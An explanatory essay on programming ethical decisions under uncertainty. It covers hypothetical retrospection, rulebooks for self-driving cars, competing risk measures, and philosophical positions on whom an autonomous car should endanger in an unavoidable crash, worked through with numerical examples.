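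Hansson proposes instead to imagine each way things could turn out and ask, from that point in the future, whether the choice was right given what the person knew when making it. The best choice is one that would be morally acceptable from every viewpoint. Suppose a factory owner fits an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building and there is never a fire. The owner can still defend the decision, because a fire was possible and the alarm would have saved lives. If there is a fire, the owner may regret not buying a far more expensive sprinkler system, but can defend not buying it because a fire was unlikely and the cost would have ruled out other investments.

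The test therefore differs from avoiding regret. Someone who turns down shares in a risky company may well regret it if the company later booms, without having made a mistake.

Nobody can examine every possible future, so Hansson suggests looking for the outcome in which each option would be hardest to defend. When the stakes are high, every option may be indefensible in some outcome. He would then choose the option whose least defensible outcome is the least bad. If *f*(*a*, *v*) is how badly option *a* violates moral requirements from viewpoint *v*, given the probabilities known at the time, this means choosing the *a* with the smallest maximum of *f*(*a*, *v*) over all *v*.

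In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned the idea into a program that builds arguments. For each possible outcome of an action, the program generates a claim that the action was acceptable and led to that outcome with a given probability. Claims for different actions can attack one another. One claim successfully attacks a second if the second's outcome violated a moral principle that the first's did not, and the second's action was also more likely to violate that principle. The second condition lets the factory owner defend a choice that turned out badly on the grounds that it was less likely than the alternative to violate the principle.

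The program picks an action that no attack succeeds against. If there isn't one, it adds up the probabilities of each action's unattacked outcomes and picks the action with the highest total. An indefensible outcome with a one-in-a-million probability barely changes this total, but under Hansson's fallback rule it could determine the choice.

### The library test

Kolker and colleagues tried the program on an imaginary university library system. A student logs on the night before a test, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would help the student, but it would use the other students' data without their consent.

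If the system recommends the book, the student will use it with a probability of 60 per cent. The chance of passing is 70 per cent with the book and 30 per cent without it, so a recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 30 to 54 per cent (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54). It also carries a 5 per cent chance that the other students will find out.

When a pass is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the program recommends the book. It still does so when discovery counts as a loss of 1, because recommending the book then has an expected value of 0.49, against 0.30 for not recommending it. When discovery counts as a loss of 5, the expected value of recommending the book drops to 0.29, and the program doesn't recommend it. The recommendation changes at a loss of 4.8. Probably no one can know whether upsetting the other students is as bad as 4.7 failed tests or 4.9, and Kolker and colleagues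 accept that exact utilities are subjective.

In all three runs the program picks the action with the higher expected value. This is because, if every outcome has a value on one scale, the action with the highest expected value can always be defended against an attack, while every other action has at least one outcome that can't be defended. With a single scale, this process of argument therefore leads to the same choice as the method Hansson criticised.

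The program is more useful when it has to combine moral theories. Kolker and colleagues added a rule against misusing data while still counting a pass as worth 1. Recommending the book breaks the rule in every outcome, so the total for its unattacked outcomes is 0. Keeping quiet wins with a total of 0.3, because it is open to attack only if the student goes on to fail, which has a probability of 0.7. The attacks also record the reasons for and against each action.

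Designers can also give some values lexical priority over others, though Kolker and colleagues concede that this brings back the problem of tiny risks.

In 2025, Kolker and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions. Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 40 per cent chance of surviving each hour without insulin, so his chance of surviving the wait is 16 per cent. A program that looked only one step ahead would put it at 40 per cent. Taking the insulin raises his chance to 75 per cent but gives Carla a 25 per cent chance of dying. If each death counts as −10, the expected value is −5 for taking the insulin and −8.4 for waiting, but a rule against theft favours waiting. The system's stakeholders can rank the moral theories in advance or give them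 equal rank.

### Rulebooks

A car has to balance many more rules than the library system does. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores how badly a possible outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the time spent above the limit, and a rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that can't avoid hitting someone then still has a reason to brake, which it wouldn't have under Ethan's labels.

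The rulebook also ranks the rules by priority, though it can leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more badly, there is a higher-priority rule it violates less badly. If two unranked rules favour different outcomes, the manufacturer is free to choose between them. In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

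They also tested a collision that the car couldn't avoid. They gave the planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When one rule covered all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When the researchers gave higher priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle, a collision that was faster but not its fault.

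This kind of rulebook compares known outcomes, but a car choosing a path doesn't know whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) therefore gives each rule a threshold and a risk measure, a formula that turns a range of possible scores into a single number. Any risk below the threshold counts as zero, so trajectories that all fall below it tie on that rule, and lower-priority rules decide between them. Huemer's objection to thresholds still applies, although a regulator can read these thresholds in the rulebook.

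### Four measures of risk

Suppose plan A does 10 units of harm with probability 0.05 and otherwise none, while plan B always does 1 unit. Four common risk measures disagree about which is better:

| Measure | What it gives | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The average harm, weighted by probability | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| Worst case | The greatest possible harm | 10 | 1 | B |
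| Value at risk, 90% level | The lowest figure that the harm has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding | 0 | 1 | A |
| Conditional value at risk, 90% level | The average harm in the worst tenth of cases | 5 | 1 | B |

Plan A has a value at risk of 0 because it does no harm 95 per cent of the time. Its conditional value at risk is the average harm in the worst tenth of cases. Half of those cases involve 10 units of harm and half involve none, so the average is 5. A common shortcut averages only the cases that exceed the value at risk, which would give 10 here because it leaves out the harmless half. The general formula for a level α is the minimum, over all numbers β, of β + E[max(harm − β, 0)] / (1 − α), where E is the expected value. For plan A, with α = 0.9, the minimum is at β = 0, which gives 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

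The two simplest measures of risk are the average outcome and the worst case, and each is hard to accept on its own. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a car doesn't crash on average. A car that chose only by the worst case would never drive, because any trip could end in a crash.

Value at risk is a compromise, but it ignores the size of losses beyond the cut-off. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one option has a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 3 and another has a 20 per cent chance of a loss of ten billion. With the cut-off at the worst 30 per cent, the second option has the lower value at risk, by 0.01, and so ranks as better. Plan A's value at risk also depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 0 at the 95 per cent level to 10 at the 96 per cent level.

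Value at risk can also hide risks that build up. Three independent uses of plan A each have a value at risk of 0 at the 90 per cent level. Together they have a 14 per cent chance of doing harm, and their combined value at risk is 10. Conditional value at risk avoids this because the figure for a combination is never more than the sum of the separate figures. This property, subadditivity, is one of four that make a risk measure "coherent". *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists conditional value at risk among the coherent measures. Banking regulators faced the same problem, and Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk in its guidelines on market risk.

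### Why the choice of measure is an ethical one

In Wongpiromsarn's main example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car holds its speed, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone will step out. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1 per cent, because some will think the car is giving way. The collision rule scores an impact by the square of its speed, which is 225 at full speed and 175 after gentle braking. Holding speed therefore has the lower expected score (0.225 against 1.75), but slowing gently has the lower worst-case score.

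The car could also brake hard and stop, or move a metre out of its lane at the same speed. Either would avoid a collision but violate, to some extent, lower-priority rules about comfort, traffic flow or lane keeping. If the designers use value at risk and tolerate a collision probability of 0.1 per cent, the car keeps its speed. If they tolerate less, it stops or moves over, depending on the threshold for leaving the lane. If they use the worst case and accept scores of up to, say, 200, it brakes gently. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every measure.

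Better data would not settle the choice between plans A and B, because people who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about how much extra weight to give to rare but serious harm. The answer may depend on a person's position. Across a thousand such choices, plan A would cause about 500 units of harm and plan B would cause 1,000, so a fleet operator has a good reason to choose A. But plan A would concentrate its harm in about 50 incidents of 10 units each, and the people in those incidents might reasonably have preferred B. Whether a designer may expose them to that risk to lower the total is a moral question, partly about how to share risk fairly, even when it looks like a software setting.

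Majumdar and Pavone suggest that a robot could learn a risk measure from how people judge risk in the same kind of task. This could make the robot's behaviour more familiar, but how much risk drivers accept doesn't show how much they may impose on pedestrians. Majumdar and Pavone also assume all costs are in money, which makes the measures easier to interpret. For a car, somebody would have to put a price on a death before anyone could choose a measure.

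### Events outside the model

All of these methods depend on a list of possible events that somebody has written or programmed a simulator to produce. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that people almost never know the real probabilities when they make a decision, and that they choose to simplify the decision when they treat the probabilities as known. The library program can accept rough terms such as "probable" instead of exact figures, but only for events on the list.

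Winfield, Blum and Liu programmed their robot's model of the world in advance, so the robot couldn't respond to changes in its surroundings. If somebody had dug a second hole, the engine would have scored a path straight into it as safe. Hansson's search for the outcome that is hardest to defend can cover only outcomes that somebody has thought of, and Kolker and colleagues entered the library program's outcomes by hand. Wongpiromsarn's example has four scenarios, all about whether a pedestrian steps into the road. If a cyclist is hidden where the car would leave its lane, that manoeuvre still has a collision risk of zero under all four measures, because even the worst case is drawn from those four scenarios.

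## Positions on what a vehicle should do in an unavoidable crash

Even if a car's makers knew every possible outcome of a crash and its exact probability, they would still have to decide whom the car should endanger. The proposed answers are easiest to compare when applied to the same case.

An automated car is carrying one passenger down a city street when its brakes fail. Two pedestrians are on a crossing straight ahead. The car can carry on towards them, swerve into a cyclist in the next lane, or steer into a wall, which endangers only the passenger. Nobody in the street has done anything wrong. Suppose the car's estimates are these:

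| Manoeuvre | Who is in danger | Chance that each dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Two pedestrians | 30% | 0.6 |
| Swerve | One cyclist | 50% | 0.5 |
| Hit the wall | One passenger | 40% | 0.4 |

The figures are imaginary, and deliberately close together, because most of the positions agree when one option is far safer than the others.

### Least expected harm

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a formula that a car could use to score each path open to it:

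f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

The function f(X) is the expected harm of path X, where s(x) is the severity of outcome x and P(x | X) is its probability. If each death counts as 1 and other harms count as 0, the last column of the table gives f(X), and the car hits the wall.

The argument for minimizing deaths has two premises: everyone's death is equally bad, and a policy is better if fewer people die under it. People also have a self-interested reason to support such a policy. Most are pedestrians on some days and passengers on others, so minimizing total deaths will usually lower their own risk.

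The best-known objection to minimising harm concerns helmets. In the version published by Zócalo Public Square, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists. The rider wearing a helmet would be badly hurt, and the rider without one would be hurt even worse, so a car that minimises harm hits the rider with the helmet. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whose dilemmas Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) put to its readers, says this sort of program looks like a targeting algorithm.

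The same thing can happen in the test case. Suppose the cyclist wears a helmet that cuts the chance of dying in a collision from 50 to 35 per cent. Swerving now has the lowest expected harm, so the car hits the cyclist, whereas it would have hit the wall if the cyclist had worn no helmet.

Goodall also raises the helmet objection and extends it to sex, age and drunkenness. According to US crash statistics that he quotes from Leonard Evans, a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age in a similar crash. A 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that could recognise these traits and was programmed only to minimise deaths would tend to steer towards sober young men.

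A defender of the formula can reply that it should count the effects of the policy as well as those of the crash. If cars are programmed to hit cyclists with helmets rather than those without, fewer people will wear helmets and more will die in ordinary accidents, so a car that ignores helmets might do less harm overall. This is probably true, but these crashes are so rare that hardly anybody would stop wearing a helmet because of them, and the policy would be unfair to the cyclist with the helmet even if nobody changed their habits.

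Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* gives a different objection to adding up harms. Suppose a driver must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or set off a rockslide that will wreck a thousand empty parked cars. Enough wrecked cars would outweigh the arm in a simple sum, but the driver should still set off the rockslide. Kauppinen would therefore count a harm only if it is serious enough relative to the other harms at stake. This restriction doesn't affect the test case, because everyone there is at risk of death.

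Goodall wanted to add agreed rules to the formula rather than use it alone. These included that property damage is better than injury, injury is better than death, and vulnerable road users come first. If no rule applies or the rules conflict, the car should "brake and evade". A car with no brakes can only evade, and the advice doesn't specify a direction.

### Equal protection

One response to the helmet case is to stop the car from using such facts. On this view, everyone on the road has the same claim to protection regardless of age, sex or health, so the car may not use these features to choose whom it hits. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) reports that German guidelines from 2017 take this position. If the car uses a standard figure of 50 per cent for any cyclist, the helmet makes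 no difference and the car hits the wall.

However, ignoring accurate information leads to more deaths. Suppose a car must hit either a 20-year-old with a 10 per cent chance of dying or a 70-year-old with a 30 per cent chance. A car that can't take age into account will hit each of them half the time, so the average risk of a death is 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if it always hit the 20-year-old. Defenders of ignoring age reply that always hitting the younger person would make the young take all of these collisions just because they are more likely to survive. Whether preventing this is worth the extra deaths depends on how many there would be, and they should be few if such choices are rare.

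Deciding what counts as a personal feature is harder. Riding a bicycle is also a fact about a person, and Robinson and colleagues worry that cars could in effect punish people for using a safer mode of transport. If the car ignores how people are travelling, it can only compare how many people each option endangers. It then rules out going straight on, which endangers two people, but has no way to decide between the cyclist and the passenger.

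Whether a victim is wearing a helmet is a physical fact about the collision, like speed, angle and whether there is a steel shell around the victim. Anyone who wants the car to ignore the helmet but consider the steel shell therefore needs a reason beyond the distinction between facts about the person and facts about the collision. Equal protection limits what a car may consider, but designers need another principle to choose the manoeuvre.

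### Protecting the worst off

The philosopher Derek Leben starts from what people would agree to under fair conditions. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Leben's algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then works out which action a self-interested person would accept from a fair bargaining position. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which place in society they would occupy. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst place by following a rule called maximin, which is to make the worst position as good as possible.

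Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes an algorithm that finds the lowest survival probability under each action and picks the action where that probability is highest. In the test case, the lowest probabilities are 70 per cent for going straight on, 50 per cent for swerving and 60 per cent for hitting the wall. The car therefore goes straight on, towards the two pedestrians, although this option has the most expected deaths.

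The example in Philosophical Disquisitions is more extreme. Four pedestrians each have a 5 per cent chance of surviving if the car stays on course, and its passenger has a 1 per cent chance if it swerves into a wall. In either case, the others have a 99 per cent chance. Maximin keeps the car on course because the lowest chance of survival is then 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Staying on course results in 3.81 expected deaths, compared with 1.03 for swerving. If the 5 and 1 per cent figures were swapped, maximin would make the car swerve.

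Leben replies first that any rule gives counterintuitive results somewhere if a machine follows it consistently. That is fair, but it defends every rule equally. He also replies that people who didn't know which person they would be might well prefer maximin. This seems doubtful. In the test case, someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people would have a 15 per cent chance of dying if the car went straight on, 12.5 per cent if it swerved and 10 per cent if it hit the wall. A self-interested person would choose the wall. They would prefer going straight on only if they cared solely about the worst position and ignored how likely they were to be in it.

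Leben also argues in *Ethics for Robots* that we should judge such algorithms by how well they solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms. But on these figures, self-interested people who expect to be pedestrians, cyclists and passengers at different times would also do better under a rule that sends the vehicle into the wall.

When two actions share the same lowest figure, the algorithm sets that figure aside and compares the next lowest. If the actions still tie at the end, it picks one at random. The first step needs careful programming. Suppose everyone in danger had a 60 per cent chance of surviving. If the program removes that figure once from each action, the second pedestrian still counts against going straight on. If it removes the figure wherever it occurs, both pedestrians disappear from the calculation, and the car may choose at random between endangering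 two people and endangering one.

Maximin also has the helmet problem. If a very good helmet cut the cyclist's risk to 25 per cent, swerving would have the best worst outcome, so the car would swerve and hit the cyclist. Philosophical Disquisitions describes the same effect as an advantage for the most fragile person in the crash, which might lead people to take fewer precautions. Leben replies that precautions are useful in so many other situations that few people would give them up.

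### Priority for passengers

Some people think a car should put its passengers first. One argument is that passengers entrust their safety to the company that makes or runs the car, so the company owes them a duty it doesn't owe strangers. Another argument is commercial. Goodall asks who would buy a car that might protect a stranger at the risk of the buyer's family. If nobody does, any lives that automated driving could save are lost. Millan Blanquel (2021), in *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, programmed a version of this position, called ethical egoism. He thinks it would need legislation, because it may be unacceptable to harm many people to save one.

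In the test case, passenger priority rules out the wall. If the car then minimises harm to everyone else, it hits the cyclist.

A special duty, though, normally permits people to help some before others, not to injure strangers. A bodyguard may shield a client from a bullet but may not pull a passer-by into its path. Kauppinen makes a similar point about letting car owners choose their own settings. Owners could perhaps choose to sacrifice themselves, but they don't seem to have a right to ensure their own survival by sacrificing an innocent person. Giving up a setting that would do this isn't too much to ask of them, since it only means accepting a tiny chance of dying in a rare kind of accident.

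The reply is that morality lets people favour themselves to some extent. Kauppinen accepts that a driver whose car is already heading for a pedestrian may perhaps be allowed to let it continue instead of steering into a ravine. He doesn't think the driver may steer towards somebody to avoid the ravine. On that view, a passenger-first car that went straight on would be easier to defend than one that swerved into the cyclist, even though going straight would probably kill more people. A programmer can't claim the driver's permission, because the programmer is in no danger.

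Passenger priority can also be a matter of degree. If the car multiplies the passenger's risk by any factor above 1.25, hitting the wall scores worse than hitting the cyclist, and the car swerves. A small bias can therefore change who gets hit. Goodall warns that a manufacturer could hide such a bias in a neural network, where people might notice it only by analysing crash trends over a long period.

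### Drawing lots

If all four people have an equal claim to survive, and no fact about them justifies choosing one over another, perhaps the car should choose at random. In the Robohub poll on Lin's dilemmas, participants preferred chance to an informed decision.

If the car picks one of the three manoeuvres at random, with equal odds, the expected number of deaths is 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it steers into the wall. The lottery also leaves the risks unequal, since each pedestrian has a 10 per cent chance of dying, the passenger about 13 per cent and the cyclist about 17 per cent.

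A designer could equalise the risks by making the more dangerous manoeuvres less likely. If the vehicle has a 42.6 per cent chance of going straight on, a 25.5 per cent chance of swerving and a 31.9 per cent chance of steering into the wall, every person has a 12.8 per cent chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is 0.51.

The lottery is a problem for Leben's algorithm, which uses chance only to break ties. Before the draw, nobody's risk under the lottery is above 12.8 per cent, whereas each pedestrian's risk under Leben's algorithm is 30 per cent. Somebody behind the veil of ignorance who cared only about the worst position should therefore prefer the lottery.

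The lottery looks less attractive after the draw. If the car has drawn the cyclist, it will impose a 50 per cent risk of death even though a less dangerous manoeuvre is still available, and the cyclist may take little comfort in the fairness of the draw. A lottery seems most reasonable when the options are about equally bad, and becomes harder to defend as the difference between them grows.

### Keeping other people out of the crash

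Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, rejects comparing victims and proposes, with collaborators at Ford, that cars should follow the duty of care that drivers already owe one another. *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, the abstract of a talk by Gerdes, describes this in US law as a duty to act reasonably, keep a lookout and control the vehicle's speed and motion.

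*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, including Gerdes, 2022) sets out the full argument that traffic law, court decisions and jury instructions together amount to a social contract for driving. Under that contract, a driver owes a duty of care to each road user but has no duty to produce the best result for society. So a car may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.

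In practice this gives three rules in order of priority: keep the duty of care to everyone, avoid harm, and obey the traffic code. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that cannot stop in time. If the opposite lane is empty, the car should cross the double yellow line. Breaking the traffic code is acceptable here because US law recognises a defence of necessity, which can excuse an offence that prevents a greater harm. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, also looks to the law of necessity for principles.

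To program this, D'Amato and colleagues define a "duty of care envelope" around the car, the smallest distance to others that satisfies the duty in the current conditions. Anyone or anything that has breached this envelope, or that the car predicts will breach it, is an "imminent hazard". While dealing with the hazard, the car must not bring any other road user or object inside the envelope. It treats every collision as equally harmful, so it never has to compare injuries.

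The drawback of that simplicity is that the car would have to hit a pedestrian at a speed likely to kill, even if it could instead scrape the side of an oncoming van and probably hurt nobody. Gerdes responds in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that nobody can know in advance how other road users will act or what a particular impact will do, so a car cannot calculate which action would do the least harm. He adds that people who follow the rules would have nothing to fear from automated cars. The uncertainty is a good reason to distrust small differences like those in the test case, but a less convincing reason to hit a pedestrian rather than scrape a van.

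D'Amato and colleagues also cite Thomson because she put rights above utility, but she accepted that the trolley driver, whose brakes had failed too, may turn towards the one workman.

It is also unclear who counts as uninvolved. Robinson and colleagues ask whether a pedestrian on the pavement is involved in a crash from the start or only once the car decides to swerve. D'Amato and colleagues can answer that the people involved are those already on course to enter the envelope. But then involvement may depend only on where the car happened to be pointing.

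### When the car itself created the danger

The duty-of-care view is most persuasive when another road user has broken a duty, for example by running a red light. Gerdes says the car should try to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else, which seems fair. In the test case, however, the pedestrians are on a crossing and the conflict arises from the car's own brake failure.

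Gerdes lists mechanical failure, fallen trees and sinkholes as possible causes of a collision, but discusses only the case where another road user is at fault. D'Amato and colleagues state that an imminent hazard may arise because the car has failed to keep its own envelope. Read literally, their requirements make the two pedestrians the hazard, even though the pedestrians have only crossed the road.

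The car may not swerve, because that would involve the cyclist. It may not hit the wall either, because the wall is outside the envelope, and D'Amato and colleagues write that the car "will not intentionally create another collision to resolve the first". So the car continues straight, using whatever ability it still has to steer and slow down to make the impact less severe. The rule was meant to leave the conflict with whoever created it, but here following it harms two people who did not create the conflict.

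Under the Florida jury instructions that D'Amato and colleagues quote, a defendant can't plead necessity after intentionally causing the emergency. They accept that a car that created the emergency may lose this defence, but they say it should still put avoiding human harm above the traffic code. On this view, the car should cross a line or mount an empty kerb if doing so would save the pedestrians, but their discussion of fault doesn't settle whether the passenger should take the impact instead.

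"The car's own fault" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a mechanical fault or someone's negligence. In Florida, courts presume that a driver who runs into the vehicle in front was negligent, but a mechanical failure in the rear vehicle can rebut the presumption. If the brakes failed despite perfect maintenance, nobody has broken a duty, so the principle of settling with the wrongdoer doesn't apply to anyone.

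The law on rescue more clearly favors the car's passengers over pedestrians. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, imagines an automated car waiting at a crossing when a distracted driver approaches from behind. The car can stay and absorb the impact, or pull aside, in which case the driver may hit a pedestrian. US common law generally imposes no duty to help a stranger, so the car may pull aside, and its passengers can fairly say they weren't at fault. But one exception is for people responsible for the predicament, such as someone who pushed a drowning man into the water.

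The car with failed brakes is closer to the exception because, like Foot's tram driver, it is about to hit people itself. Goodall adds that a duty-based theory might require a rescue only when the rescuer's sacrifice is comparable to the danger to the victim, and that nobody has defined "comparable". A 40 per cent risk to one passenger would probably count as comparable to a 30 per cent risk to each of two pedestrians.

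The duty-of-care view could allow for this by counting everybody outside the car as uninvolved when the danger starts with the car, so the car could aim for the wall. This would be a better fit than the literal version for Gerdes's promise to people who follow the rules. But the passenger hasn't broken any duty either, so the change needs a reason for treating the passenger differently from the cyclist.

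### Whether the passenger accepted the risk

Kauppinen offers such a reason, based on the philosopher Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence. In one of McMahan's cases, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through freak circumstances, and the car heads towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence, because the driver chose to do something that carried a risk to others. The driver deserves no blame but is "liable" to the harm, meaning he has lost some of his right not to suffer it.

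Kauppinen's version has a man called Jerry riding in his own self-driving car, which he keeps in good order. It goes out of control and must either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Even a careful user of an automated car knows, or should know, that the car may one day put somebody in serious danger, and usually has a reasonable alternative.
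2. Anyone who is responsible in this way for creating a dangerous situation is liable to some of the harm.
3. A person sunbathing in a park isn't liable to harm from traffic.
4. A third party who can direct the danger towards either of them should direct it towards the liable person, unless something more important is at stake.
5. The car's programmer is a third party.

The programmer should therefore make the car direct the risk, or most of it, towards Jerry. In the test case that means the wall.

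Kauppinen uses two more cases to explain what responsibility means here. In one, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck, and the driver can avoid them only by hitting a man on the footpath. In the other, three marathon runners end up in a similar position because misleading signs have sent them onto an open road. Kauppinen thinks the truck driver should not hit the man to save the students, but that a driver who meets the runners may steer towards one bystander to save them, because they couldn't have known the risk they were creating. Kauppinen doubts that a car could make such distinctions in real time, but a car can detect that it has a passenger without assessing what anyone knew or intended.

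The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin reject the first premise. They argue that a person whose automated car crashes did the same as every other user and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame but not liability, because Jerry took a gamble, however small, that Janey didn't take.

This works reasonably well for an owner like Jerry, but less well for someone who hails a driverless taxi. Kauppinen compares users to supervisors, who share responsibility for the people who work for them. But a taxi passenger can't inspect the brakes and has no more control over maintenance than someone on a bus. The company that runs the taxi is far more responsible than the passenger, but it isn't in the car. No manoeuvre can shift the physical danger to the company, so it can only pay compensation afterwards.

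Some passengers haven't accepted the risk. A child may be in the car because a parent put them there. Kauppinen allows that a driver taking a heart attack patient to hospital isn't liable, since the consequences of refusing to drive would have been too serious. A disabled person with no other way to travel may have a similar excuse. A fixed rule that favours people outside the car would treat all of these people like Jerry.

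Kauppinen's fifth premise, that the programmer has no special obligations to Jerry or Janey, is also open to doubt, because a carmaker has sold Jerry a car. Anyone who thinks the sale creates a special duty will reject the premise, but they would still have to show that the duty extends to injuring someone else on Jerry's behalf.

Because Jerry's liability is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car might draw lots, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. If the car in the test case hit the wall four times out of five and the cyclist otherwise, the passenger would have a 32 per cent chance of dying and the cyclist a 10 per cent chance. The expected number of deaths would rise from 0.40 to 0.42. The 4/5 is only an illustration, and the argument does not determine the exact odds. The underlying claim is that if somebody must bear the risk and one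 person did a little more than the others to create it, that person should bear more of it. This seems right for an owner who chose to travel by car, but it is much less clear for a taxi passenger.

### The verdicts compared

| Position | What the car does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Least expected harm | Hits the wall | Fewest expected deaths (0.4) |
| Least expected harm, cyclist wearing a helmet | Swerves into the cyclist | The cyclist's risk falls to 35% |
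| Equal protection, standard risk figures | Hits the wall | The helmet doesn't count |
| Equal protection, counting heads only | Undecided between cyclist and wall | One person in danger either way |
| Protecting the worst off | Goes straight on | No individual's risk is above 30% |
| Passenger priority | Swerves into the cyclist | Least harm to people outside the car |
| Risk-equalising lottery | Any of the three | Everyone has a 12.8% risk before the draw |
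| Duty of care, read literally | Goes straight on, slowing if it can | Brings in nobody new |
| More risk for those who took the ride | Hits the wall, or does so four times in five | Only the passenger is liable |

Under both maximin and the duty-of-care view, the car should continue straight, but for unrelated reasons. Maximin favours this because each pedestrian's risk is lower than the cyclist's or the passenger's, and the duty-of-care view favours it because the pedestrians are already in the car's path. If each pedestrian's risk rose to 45 per cent, the car should steer into the wall under maximin but still continue straight under the duty-of-care view.

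Millan Blanquel found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement between ethical theories in simulation. The program ranked eight ethical concerns differently under five theories (utilitarian, Kantian, Rawlsian, altruist and egoist) and chose a manoeuvre under each. In one scenario, it turned left under all five. In another, the utilitarian version stayed on course and harmed one person, while the Kantian and altruist versions turned left to avoid pedestrians, although the altruist version rated this as more dangerous for the passengers.

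The positions would also agree more in the test case if the wall were less dangerous. That is often realistic, since Goodall notes that a collision at 30 miles per hour is far safer for somebody inside a modern car than for somebody outside it. If the passenger's risk were 10 per cent instead of 40, least expected harm, equal protection with standard figures, maximin and Kauppinen's argument would all favour the wall, and the risk-equalising lottery would pick it about 65 per cent of the time. Passenger priority would still send the car towards the cyclist, but only if the passenger's life were weighted at more than five times the cyclist's. The literal duty-of-care rule would still send the car towards the pedestrians, which is a good reason to amend it for cases where the car's equipment has failed.

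## Whether a vehicle ever faces such a choice

The verdicts on the car with failed brakes assume that such crashes happen, that the car knows the odds, and that it can still steer into a cyclist or a wall. Some critics say the choice is too rare to matter, and others say no car could know enough to make it. Rebecca Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, argues that the physics of tyres leaves the car no such choice. Any of these objections could be right even if the others were wrong.

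### How rare the choice would be

In *Yikes* (2016), Brad Templeton, who writes and lectures about driverless cars, argues that such choices are rare. He had never read of a death or serious injury in which a driver couldn't avoid hitting someone but could choose whom. He guessed that people drive hundreds of billions of miles between such crashes. The evidence is thin, and Templeton himself asks for a proper study. Drivers who swerve in a split second rarely describe it afterwards as choosing a victim, so a lack of news stories doesn't show much.

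Templeton expects driverless cars to face the choice even less often, because brake failure, the usual cause in the examples, "won't happen to robocars -- ever". The cars are commonly designed with two braking systems and two steering systems, test their brakes at every use, and go in for repair at the first sign of trouble. "Ever" is too strong, since a software error or a loss of power might disable both braking systems at once. Engineers also still plan for partial failures. Van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System*, calculate which manoeuvres a car could still perform with its front brakes weakened or dead. But redundancy makes sudden, total brake failure a poor model of a typical crash.

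David Twohig, formerly of the driverless taxi company Waymo, went further in August 2026. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), he calls the trolley problem a myth because, in theory, an autonomous car could never face an accident it couldn't prevent. The French car site doubts this, and a collision in Santa Monica seven months earlier suggests the doubt is reasonable.

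The usual reply to the rarity objection is that rare events recur across a large fleet. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives official US figures of 39,254 road deaths in 2024 and 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. If a dilemma came up every 300 billion miles, a company whose software drove every car in the country would meet about 11 a year. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), so at that rate they would have had about a 1 in 1,500 chance of meeting one.

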